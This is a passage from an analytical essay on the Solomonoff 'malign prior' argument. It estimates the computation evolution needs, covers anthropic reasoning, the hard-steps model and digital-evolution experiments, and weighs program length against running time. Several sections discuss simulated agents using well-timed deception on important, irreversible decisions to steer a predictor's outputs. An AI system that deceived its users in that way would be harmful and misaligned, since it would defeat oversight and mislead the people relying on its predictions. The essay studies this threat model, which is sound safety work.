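| Weather for 600 million years | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | Air, in large uniform blocks | Living things, soil and detailed chemistry |
| Animal brains (Cotra) | 10^41 FLOP | Nervous systems since the first neurons | Bodies and surroundings |
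| Landauer bound (Erdil) | 10^45 FLOP | Information processing that the Earth's energy could support | The cost of simulating physical processes |
| Molecular simulation (Meandering Moose) | 10^60 FLOP | 10^44 atoms, with one FLOP per atom per second | Most of the Earth's atoms and nearly all fast motion |
| Whole Earth in femtosecond steps | 10^81 FLOP | 10^50 atoms, with one FLOP per atom per step | Most of the work of calculating forces; the Sun and the rest of space |
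| Life on Earth (Kurian) | 10^60 physical operations | State changes in the protein fibres of cells with nuclei | Bacteria, other processes in cells and the environment |
| Observable universe (Lloyd) | 10^120 physical operations | The most state changes its energy allows | The extra cost of using a conventional computer |
| Grid of Planck-sized cells | 10^243 cell updates | Every point in the observable universe, including empty space | The work within each update and the cost of exact quantum simulation |

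## Allowing for failed attempts and for evolution that stalls

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of what animal brains did on a planet where evolution succeeded. A program that starts from simple laws may have to run many planets before intelligence evolves on one of them, and the computation spent on the failures adds to its running time. If every planet has the same chance,

expected FLOP = FLOP per planet / chance of success per planet.

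The correction therefore depends on the chance that evolution produces intelligence, which can't be estimated from Earth's history because Earth is a single example and only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to ask the question.

### What one success shows

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. If intelligence is easy to evolve, a smooth series of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. If it is hard, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and human-level intelligence does so on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. With Cotra's total, the expected computation is around 10^41 FLOP in the easy case and 10^1041 in the hard one. In either case, though, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors. This is a selection effect, in which the way observers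 come to exist guarantees what they observe.

Most other traits don't have this problem. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses the example of sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so if sonar were very hard to evolve, they would probably not find it on their planet. Suppose someone thinks sonar is equally likely to exist on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence on Earth is not similar evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because observers would find it on their own planet however rarely it evolves.

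That conclusion relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Its main rival adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Before they see their room numbers, people who follow SSA think heads and tails equally likely, while people who follow SIA think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Someone who then learns she is in one of the first ten rooms should give heads a probability of 100/101 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

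If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 10^1000 times as many civilisations as if it is hard. Under SIA, someone who began with even odds should therefore end up thinking easy intelligence 10^1000 times as likely. Evidence that favoured hard intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion would only reduce that to 10^976. There is some evidence against intelligence arising quickly almost everywhere, because humans evolved late in the Earth's life and see no sign of aliens, and few observers would see either if it did. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not anything like as rare as 1 in 10^1000.

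But almost none of this confidence comes from biology. SIA also makes us certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially gave that idea any probability above zero. Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between SIA and SSA. The correction for failed planets is modest under SIA, but under SSA it could be almost any size until other evidence limits it.

### Octopuses and crows

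The best evidence of that kind is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved once among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and deceive one another to protect their food. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a worm's nervous system to complex learning therefore does not seem to take extraordinary luck on a planet like Earth.

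Shulman sees three ways to read this. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between crows or octopuses and people. Or the worm-like ancestor may already have had an unusually promising kind of nervous system, and comparing its descendants would not reveal this because they all inherited it. Traits that seem to have evolved independently can depend on a shared inheritance. Eyes seem to have evolved independently dozens of times, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

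The absence of a second human-level species is also weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans have driven many animals to extinction and occupy the niche for dominant tool users, so the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

Evidence from convergent evolution covers almost exactly the period in Cotra's sum, which starts with the first neurons. It gives some assurance that the evolution of intelligence over those 600 million years was not a fluke, at least up to the level of a crow, but none about the three billion years before, when life, complex cells and neurons appeared.

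### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that timing could also be evidence about the earlier steps. Evolution took most of the Earth's habitable period to produce people. If the process normally took far less time, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it normally took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence normally takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it appears only on the few planets where unlikely events happened early enough.

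In his model, evolution must complete some number N of hard steps in order. A hard step has a constant chance per unit time, and its expected waiting time is much longer than the habitable period. If step i has a rate λ_i, its chance of happening within a time T is about λ_i × T, as long as that product is small. For all N steps,

chance of finishing by T ≈ λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_N × T^N / N!

where N! (1 × 2 × … × N) allows for the fixed order. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by 2^N.

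Successful planets therefore provide almost no evidence of how hard the steps were. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with the example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in a typical success they take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take about a third of an hour in a success, because only people who open it quickly finish in time. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, the early appearance of life does not show that life starts easily.

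The timing does limit the number of hard steps. In successful runs the hard steps are evenly spaced on average, and the time left at the end is about as long as a typical gap between steps. Roughly 1.1 billion of the Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remain, which is consistent with four or five hard steps. With seven, only 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

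### Many planets or a longer run

Erdil used the model to ask how much failed planets add to the computation evolution needs. He started from Hanson's estimate that civilisations which expand through space arise about a billion light-years apart. A cube a billion light-years on each side contains about 10^20 planets, so each planet has a chance of about 10^-20 of producing such a civilisation in ten billion years. Civilisations that never expand could be far more common, which would make the chance of intelligence higher.

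One way to expect a success is to simulate 10^20 planets, which would raise Cotra's total to 10^61 FLOP. The other is to keep one planet going for longer. Since the chance grows as T^N, the run has to be 10^(20/N) times longer:

| Hard steps | Factor by which the run must grow | Increase in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 66 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 33 |
| 5 | 10^4 | 13 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 |

Erdil favoured about ten steps, which gives a run of 1,000 billion years. This is too short, because the power law is only accurate while the chance is small. For ten equally hard steps, the exact chance of finishing in 1,000 billion years is about 2 per cent. A 50 per cent chance takes about 2,100 billion years, which adds only one more bit.

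A more serious weakness is the assumption that the steps are equally hard. Suppose there are two steps, with chances of 10^-2 and 10^-18 of happening in the original period. The chance of both is about 10^-20, but a run 10^10 times longer would still almost certainly fail, because the harder step needs a factor of 10^18. The table therefore shows the most favourable case for each number of steps. Nobody can check from the fossil record whether the steps were equally hard because, as Hanson's locks show, a step that is slightly too slow for the Earth leaves the same trace as one that is a trillion times too slow.

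The longer run also requires a world that stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom give the rule that a star's lifetime is proportional to its mass to the power of -2.5, so a star that lasts 100 times as long as the Sun has about 16 per cent of the Sun's mass. Small stars are common, but nobody knows how many of their planets could support life for that long. A universe with other laws, such as the Game of Life, may have no stars, so this limit may not apply there.

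The running time of a program that simulates a whole universe already includes the failed attempts. At the density Erdil assumed, the observable universe contains about 4 × 10^25 planets. Even if the chance of intelligence evolving were only 10^-20 per planet, it would evolve about 400,000 times within Lloyd's 10^120 operations. If the chance were 1 in 10^1000, the universe would have to be more than 10^974 times as large for intelligence to be expected to evolve even once, unless planets lasted longer.

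### Did the Earth have any hard steps?

Carter treated the Earth as an unchanging environment in which evolution's progress depended on chance. Mills, Macalady and colleagues question that in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025). They suggest that there may have been no hard steps, and that evolution could not proceed until the planet changed.

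They examine the five most popular candidates for improbable steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are called improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But earlier or parallel cases may have died out without a trace. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, come from bacteria that another cell swallowed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed the significance of their fossils.

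Evolving an ability once can also prevent it from evolving again. The first organisms to have it may occupy every niche where a rival could have developed it. Later organisms may destroy the conditions that made an earlier step possible. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which would have spoiled the chemistry that started life.

Oxygen could also provide a simple explanation for why people appeared so late. Mills and colleagues estimate, from the highest-altitude permanent settlements, that long-term human life needs at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has stayed above that level for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. If so, people arrived soon after the planet became fit for them, and no improbable step is needed to explain the delay.

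Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, but they propose a test. If they are right, telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets that are old enough. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any single step could have waited for the right conditions. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between the steps to match both one another and the time the Earth has left. He adds that an apparently empty universe requires a very small chance somewhere.

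The spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. The average gap between the five candidates is 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, or between a quarter and a half of the average. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average. If five steps were scattered at random through the period, the standard deviation should be about 85 per cent of the average gap. The real steps are, if anything, more regular than the model predicts, although five events are too few to be sure. Hanson's point about the empty universe is stronger, but the universe could be empty because suitable planets are rare or because something stops civilisations from spreading, and neither would make intelligence hard to evolve on a planet like this one.

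If Mills and colleagues are right, the correction for failures on Earth-like planets is small. A simulation would still have to run the billions of years of geology that put oxygen into the air, and it would need planets where this happens.

### When a search takes exponential time

Hard steps may have long waiting times, but those times are fixed. A deeper worry is that the waiting time may grow so fast with the complexity of what evolution has to find that no run of reasonable length is enough. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies how the time depends on L, the number of letters in the DNA sequence that has to change. Polynomial time grows like L^2 or L^3, and exponential time grows like 2^L. For an average bacterial gene of 1,000 letters, L^3 is a billion and 2^L is about 10^301.

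In the basic model, a population drifts through possible sequences by single mutations, and natural selection does not guide it until the sequence is close enough to a target. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the target at about three-quarters of its positions. If a fraction d of the positions is wrong, a mutation corrects one with probability d/3, since only one of the three possible replacements is right, and spoils a correct one with probability 1 - d. These probabilities are equal when d = 3/4, so random mutation tends to move the population back to that distance whenever it gets closer to the target.

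This produces a sharp threshold. The search takes polynomial time if the target region includes sequences that are wrong at up to three-quarters of their positions. If the region is narrower, the expected time is exponential, even for a population that starts only a few mutations outside it. Even with many searches running at once, the chance that any of them succeeds in polynomial time remains tiny if they start far from the target and their number grows only polynomially with L.

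What does help is to start close to the target again and again. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process. A genome might keep making spare copies of an existing gene that is only a few mutations away from a useful new one. Most copies drift off, but new ones keep coming. Suppose three letters out of 1,000 are wrong. The chance that the next three mutations correct all of them is

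(3/3,000) × (2/3,000) × (1/3,000) ≈ 2 × 10^-10,

or about one in 4.5 billion. That is a small number of attempts for bacteria, whereas trying sequences at random would take about 10^602.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke wrote that the Chatterjee paper "uses lots of math to say little of consequence" and compared its ideas to old creationist arguments. The exponential result doesn't show that evolution on Earth was impossible. Biologists already believed that new genes mostly come from old ones, and that selection usually rewards partial progress. The result matters more for a program with arbitrary simple laws, because nothing guarantees that its world will have partial rewards or spare copies of nearly useful parts. Without them, the time evolution needs there may grow exponentially with the complexity of the organisms.

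### Evolution inside computers

Experiments with digital organisms show how much partial rewards matter. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. Programs that performed any of nine logical operations on strings of bits received extra processing time. The hardest operation, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing it multiplied a program's speed by 32.

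After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. By the paper's figures, each run took about 10^10 instructions, which a modern laptop can execute in well under an hour. The researchers then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler operations, in 36 different combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so no particular intermediate step was essential.

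When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. These populations tried more variants than those that also received intermediate rewards, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and without intermediate rewards nothing guided the populations toward EQU. Even with those rewards, three of the 23 successes depended on a mutation just before EQU evolved that was harmful when it appeared.

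Avida leaves two large gaps, because the researchers wrote the first self-copying program and chose a set of rewards that led up to EQU. A life-bearing program has to produce both the first self-copier and the rewards from its laws.

The first gap can be crossed, at least in some artificial worlds. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a very simple language called BFF. In each round, or epoch, the software joined programs into random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and split the result in two. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. There were no rewards and no built-in way of reproducing.

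Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They were rarely there from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, so the team concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs rewrote one another.

Later work changed that explanation. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier work, introduced a test that detects self-copying programs when they first appear instead of when they take over. The BFF system went through 5 million programs on average before it produced one, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random. Making half of the bytes valid instructions reduced the number of random draws to 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced it to 94,000. Interaction between programs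 therefore wasn't a powerful way to find self-copying programs, although those programs needed it to spread.

Twenty-nine million is about 2^25, so finding a self-copying program in BFF takes about as much luck as flipping 25 heads in a row. Self-copying programs are much harder to find in SUBLEQ, a language with a single type of instruction. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant of the language. When they started from random programs in either version, no self-copying program had appeared after billions of executions. The chance of drawing one particular string of 25 bytes is 2^-200, or about 1 in 10^60. Other strings may work too, so the real chance could be much better, but small changes in the rules still make an enormous difference to the waiting time.

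Nobody has seen self-copying programs evolve into intelligent agents with plans in worlds like these. But runs that take minutes or hours are weak evidence of what 10^41 or 10^120 operations would produce.

### Slow worlds and stuck worlds

Populations in Avida that are rewarded only for EQU are slow to evolve it. Mutation can still turn any program into any other, so the chance of EQU is never zero, and it would evolve in a long enough run. The universal prior does not penalise the extra time. But a stuck world settles into a state from which intelligence can never develop, and it stays there however long it runs.

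Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe earlier work by Walter Fontana, who let simple functions act on one another at random. The whole population often turned into copies of the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, so nothing new could appear. Small grids in the Game of Life usually stall in a similar way, with only a few motionless blocks and some blinking patterns remaining after a busy start.

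Any deterministic world of fixed size must eventually repeat itself, because B bits of memory allow only 2^B states, and once a state recurs, everything after it recurs too. With 400 bits, a repeat isn't forced for about 10^120 steps, so this limit is no obstacle in itself, but a world could fall into a short cycle long before then. Random mutation is a good protection against this. A deterministic program can't produce true randomness, but it can include a short pseudorandom number generator, as the BFF experiments did.

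Evolution can also stall while life continues to flourish. Shulman and Bostrom consider a planet where a nervous system evolves quickly but is usually of a kind that cannot develop into human-level intelligence. The animals that have it then occupy all the places where a better kind might have evolved. Hanson calls this a "try-once" step, as opposed to a "try-try" step, which evolution can attempt until it succeeds. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that the genetic code and symbolic language were similar obstacles. A code and the machinery that reads it are useless without each other, so both have to develop together. They conjecture that lineages which miss this narrow path may settle into stable forms of life that never progress further. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed such a lineage.

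Disasters create an intermediate case. If an asteroid wipes out all progress about once every ten billion years, a longer run consists of many separate attempts. With a 10^-20 chance of success per attempt, evolution needs about 10^20 attempts, whatever the number of hard steps, so Erdil's saving from a longer run disappears. Shulman and Bostrom expect intelligence to appear mostly after an unusually long gap between disasters, or after a series of disasters that happened to spare some organisms with earlier innovations.

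If evolution stalls in one world, it can start again in another. A large universe allows this automatically if conditions vary from planet to planet. A program for a small universe can run through all possible starting patterns in turn, which takes only a short extra routine. The extra attempts mostly add running time, although agents who evolve in one world among a vast number will have less chance of controlling the output.

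If the laws rule out life, as they might in a language even less favorable than SUBLEQ, no starting pattern will help, and the program has to contain different laws. Singling out a suitable set adds about ten bits to the program if one in a thousand sets of laws allows evolution to continue, and about 100 bits if only one in 10^30 does.

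## Weighing the program when running time is free

A program needs extra bits to pick out laws that allow life, but none to apply those laws for longer. The universal prior's probability for a string x, M(x), is a sum in which each term is 2^(-ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the length of a program p that prints x. The term is the same whether p prints x after ten steps or after 10^41. By contrast, the speed prior in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) divides each term by t, the number of steps p takes to print x.

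Suppose two 128-bit programs print the same ten-bit string. One finishes in ten steps, and the other takes 10^41 steps, which would take a computer performing 10^18 steps per second more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Each program adds 2^(-128), or about 3 × 10^-39, to the string's probability. If the next bit matches the slow program's output but not the fast one's, the slow program keeps its full weight.

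### Programs that never stop

A long run could still make a program longer if the program had to contain the number of steps. Writing out a typical number near 10^41 takes about 136 bits, and one near 10^120 takes about 399. But a program needs such a number only if something has to happen at a particular step.

Leike defines the prior with a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input tape in one direction, writes its output tape in one direction and calculates on a third tape. The machine can't change what it has printed, so a program counts towards x as soon as its output begins with x, whether or not it ever halts. A program that applies the laws to every cell, prints the state of one cell and repeats has the same length whether life appears on the thousandth repetition or the 10^120th.

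Leike compares the shortest program that prints x and then halts, with length K(x), to the shortest program whose output merely begins with x, with length Km(x). They satisfy

Km(x) ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is the same for all strings. Dropping the requirement to halt therefore never costs more than a fixed number of bits, and it can save some. To print exactly a million 1s and halt, a program has to contain the number one million in some form. An endless loop does not.

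Even when a program needs a number, a larger one can take fewer bits to specify. For example, Mark Xu writes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a program that does something 2^10 times may be simpler than one that does it 2^9 - 1 times. Similarly, "10^41" takes a few characters, while a random number half as large takes more than forty digits. The read-out rule may still have to specify a late starting moment, which takes bits.

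### Why the definition leaves out time

The prior is meant to work for any pattern a computer could generate, however slowly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls a predictor universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the right ones for every computable source of data. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no predictor with a time limit can be universally reliable.

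For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a definite sequence of bits on which the predictor never does better than a coin flip. At each step, the computer runs the predictor on the bits so far and adds a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

Suppose the predictor ignores every program that takes more than a billion steps per bit. A computer could run this predictor, so Putnam's procedure produces a sequence that defeats it. The program for that sequence can be quite short, since it contains only the predictor's instructions and the rule for choosing the next bit. It must take more than a billion steps per bit, because otherwise the predictor would have included it and eventually learned the pattern. A predictor with a higher limit would still be defeated by a slower sequence, but if there is no limit, the program keeps its full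 weight.

Program length also depends less on the choice of machine than running time does. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most the length of a translator, so, as Leike notes, it changes the prior's error bound only by a constant. Running times can differ by a factor that keeps growing with the input. A one-tape machine needs roughly n^2 steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, because it has to move its head back and forth, while a two-tape machine needs roughly n. For a million symbols, the difference is a factor of about a million.

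The real world may also be slow to compute, at least on a conventional computer if its laws are quantum. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because it predicts experiments well, and they do not consider it less likely for being slow to simulate. A penalty for running time would count against the true laws of physics as well as against the program that produces life.

Sterkenburg questions whether covering every computable source makes a prior universal, because nature may not be computable. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". A more modest defence is that people can only use computable methods of prediction, so a method that does nearly as well as all of those is good enough. This defence requires no assumption about nature, and it also gives a reason to include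 slow methods.

### Dominance and the error bound

The mathematical basis for both defences is a property called dominance. For every computable way P of assigning probabilities to strings, there is a constant c greater than zero such that

M(x) ≥ c × P(x) for every string x.

Leike takes c to be 2^(-K(P)), where K(P) is the length of the shortest description of P. The prior M can be written as a weighted sum of probability assignments, including every computable one. Since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as any single term. If P has a 128-bit description, M gives every string at least 2^(-128) times the probability that P gives it.

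Sterkenburg uses dominance to limit the total loss from bad predictions. The loss on each bit is -log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came. It is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 for a coin flip, and about 6.6 if the predictor gave the bit a probability of only 1 per cent. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so losses add up, and the total loss of M on x is -log2 M(x). Dominance then gives

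loss of M ≤ loss of P + K(P).

If P can be described in 128 bits, M's total loss is at most 128 bits more than P's, however long the data are.

If the data come from a program with no randomness, a predictor given the program has zero loss, so M's total loss is at most 128 bits. Each error adds at least one bit to that loss, which again limits M to about one error per bit of the program. Leike also gives a looser bound of about 1.4 errors per bit, from a theorem that also covers random sources.

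With a random source, even a predictor that knows P makes errors. If it makes E errors on average, Leike's bound on the extra errors that M makes is

K(P) × ln 4 + √(2 × E × K(P) × ln 16).

For a 128-bit description and a million unavoidable errors, this is about 26,800 extra errors, or 2.7 per cent. With 100 million unavoidable errors, the increase is about 0.27 per cent. None of these bounds depends on the source's running time.

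The bounds limit the number of errors but not their timing, so they don't rule out the well-timed deception in Christiano's argument. A reader's review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that enough data should remove this danger, because in any computable world M eventually predicts as well as the best program, so agents who depart from the true data lose their influence.

The review also points out two weaknesses in this reassurance. Nobody can compute how much data is enough, and the guarantee may fail when the data depend on M's own predictions. M is not computable, so a world that contains it may not be computable either. Another reader replied that agents could limit their deception to important decisions where the predictor never learns the right answer. This seems right, since evidence can't eliminate a program whose errors nobody observes. Even when there is feedback,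 it may come too late if the decision is irreversible.

### Why nobody can compute the prior

Putnam's argument also applies to M. If a computer could calculate M's predictions, it could use them to generate a sequence on which M never did better than a coin flip. That would contradict the error bound, so no computer can calculate M's predictions.

We can approximate M(x) from below by running every program for more and more steps and adding a program's weight to the total when its output begins with x. The total approaches M(x), but we cannot tell at any stage how much is still missing.

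A single program found late in the search can greatly change a prediction. Suppose that after 10^40 steps the search has found one 30-bit program that prints 01010 and another that prints 01011, so after 0101 the two possible next bits look equally likely. At step 10^41, a 20-bit program prints 01011. It has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program, so the probability that the next bit is 1 rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. A life-bearing program would also arrive late, and a search that stopped too early would miss it.

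### Four ways to predict a person's typing

More computation can also go with a shorter program. Xu considers a user of the prior who wants to predict what a certain person will type next, and lists four kinds of program that could do it:

| What the program simulates | What the program must contain | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the immediate surroundings | The detailed state of one brain, one body and one room | About 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain |
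| The whole Earth | The state of a planet, and a way to find the person | At least 10^65 FLOP per simulated second, if it follows every atom |
| The whole universe from its beginning | The laws, a simple starting state, and a way to find the typing | Up to 10^120 physical operations |
| Another universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours | The other universe's laws and starting state, and a read-out rule | The other universe's history as well as the simulation of ours |

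The local simulation needs the least computation, but it has to start with a particular brain. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so recording just one bit about each would take 100 trillion bits. A program could shorten this record by calculating how genes and experience produced the connections. But the experience came from parents, schools and books, so the program would have to simulate those too. It could shorten their description only by simulating what produced them.

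The same reasoning extends back to the beginning of the universe. Xu thinks the universe's initial conditions are probably simpler than the Earth's, so a program that simulates the whole universe may well be shorter than one that simulates a planet or a room. The program doesn't need to describe the galaxies, the Earth, the person's ancestors or the person, because the laws produce them. Some of this saving is lost because finding one person's typing in a whole universe is harder than finding it in a simulation built around that person, and Xu expects the instructions for this to be very complicated.

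Chance could reduce the saving further. If the laws leave some events to chance, they don't determine that this person will exist. The program would then need extra bits to specify the relevant chance events, or need to run every possible history and pick out the right one. Xu claims only that simulating the universe may be the shortest option.

Xu invents a programming language called python^10 to explain why the fourth program could be shorter still. It works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter or digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the programmer can type exec with each letter repeated ten times, then put an ordinary Python program inside quotation marks. A program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters when written directly and 66 with exec. Each additional letter of code adds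 ten characters to the direct version but only one to the exec version, so using exec is shorter for almost any longer program.

A program could also produce our universe indirectly, by simulating another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If the other universe's laws are much simpler than ours, this program may be shorter than one that describes our universe directly. It would run two universes instead of one, but the universal prior does not penalize the extra running time. Whether the program is shorter depends on how simple the other universe is and how many bits it takes to locate the right output in it.

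### Guesses at the length of a life-bearing program

Xu estimates the length by adding up the parts of a program based on the Game of Life. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written its rules in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. (A byte is eight bits.) Xu uses the smallest figure, reasoning that agents can concentrate on people whose universal machine makes the agents' own universe simple. A friend told Xu that the 6-byte version contains closer to 4 bytes of information.

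The starting pattern needs more bytes. Xu guesses that an eight-by-eight square of cells, which takes 8 bytes at one bit per cell, can hold a pattern that leads to intelligent life. Xu bases this guess on two small patterns: the smallest one that grows without limit in the Game of Life, which has 10 cells, and a 12-cell one that copies itself in a variant called HighLife. Xu allows at most 2 more bytes for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000.

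These are guesses, and Xu says so, writing "I do not know" and "I'm not an expert". The guess about the starting pattern is the weakest. Growing without limit and copying are both far easier than evolving intelligence, and nobody has found a pattern of any size that evolves intelligence. An eight-by-eight square has 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, possible patterns, and perhaps none of them would do so.

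Christiano's guess is even lower. He expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably produce rich universes where life could arise. By Delahaye and Zenil's method of counting, there are 10,000 two-state machines with two symbols and about 11 billion four-state ones, so picking out one machine takes between 13 and 33 bits. The implied weights are:

| Guess | Length in bits | Weight |
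|---|---|---|
| Christiano, two states and two symbols | 13 | 1 × 10^-4 |
| Christiano, four states and two symbols | 33 | 9 × 10^-11 |
| Xu, low end (10 bytes) | 80 | 8 × 10^-25 |
| Xu, central guess (16 bytes) | 128 | 3 × 10^-39 |
| Xu, high end (1,000 bytes) | 8,000 | 6 × 10^-2409 |

The first two rows probably underestimate the program's length, because they cover only the machine's table of rules and leave out any bits for a special starting pattern or a read-out rule. The length also depends on the number of symbols, since the table needs an entry for every combination of state and symbol. With six symbols instead of two, a four-state machine has 24 entries, each with 48 possibilities, and takes about 134 bits. That is close to Xu's central guess, but the agreement means little because nobody has shown that intelligence would evolve in either kind of world.

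A program's weight also depends on the choice of universal machine. The 6-byte and 96-byte versions of the Game of Life differ in length by 720 bits, which changes the weight by a factor of about 10^217.

### Comparing the program with its rivals

Predictions depend on the relative weights of programs, so a program with a weight of 3 × 10^-39 can still matter. Every program that can match a long and complicated record has a tiny weight. If the intended program is 1,000 bits long and the life-bearing program is 990, the life-bearing program has 1,024 times the weight. These lengths must cover everything needed to reproduce the data so far, including the read-out rule.

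Xu argues that before anyone uses the prior for an important decision, they will have given it at least a million bytes of information, so only programs at least that long will remain. The life-bearing program needs only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes to specify a universe with agents, which leaves almost all of them for making the agents likely to care about that particular decision.

This doesn't follow, because a program can be much shorter than the data it prints. A megabyte of typing might come from simple laws and a fairly short rule for finding the keyboard. If some of the data can't be compressed, every program that prints the data, including the life-bearing one, has to contain that incompressible information. So we can't assume that the life-bearing program has a full million bytes available for specifying its laws and locating the keyboard. Xu concedes that the estimate has some "cart-horse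 issues".

When running time doesn't affect a program's weight, a life-bearing program loses no weight for the time evolution takes. The same is true of an intended program that simulates our universe from the beginning, so ignoring running time favors neither. Life-bearing programs outweigh intended ones only if they have fewer bits in total or if there are enough of them to make up for their extra length, and nobody has shown either.

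## Adding the cost of saying when and where to read the output

A life-bearing program can simulate a universe for any number of steps without becoming longer, but it also has to turn part of that universe into a string of bits. The simplest read-out rules begin immediately, such as printing the state of one cell in the Game of Life at every tick. Evolved agents can't use such a rule. If they take 10^41 ticks to appear, the program has already printed 10^41 bits they couldn't influence, and the first bit that differs from the user's data eliminates the program. Xu discusses this objection in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. To give the agents any control, the read-out rule has to skip the time before they exist, and specifying how much time to skip may take many extra bits.

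### An arbitrary starting moment

If nothing distinguishes the starting tick from the others, the program must specify it with a typical number near 10^41, which takes about 136 bits. Marking where the number ends takes about 15 more bits with a standard code. The 136 bits alone reduce the program's weight by a factor of about 10^41, which is roughly the number of ticks skipped. A speed prior that divides a program's weight by its running time would reduce it by about the same factor, so specifying an arbitrary starting moment brings back the time penalty that the universal prior leaves out.

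Wyeth credits this difficulty to the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth concludes that evolution in the agents' universe probably has to be fairly quick, because the code needed to pick out a very late time may be too complicated. The program could avoid specifying the time as a number by starting to read when intelligent life appears, but it would then need a definition of intelligent life. Wyeth points out that the program could use that definition to find the predictor in the user's own universe, which would be simpler than adding a second universe.

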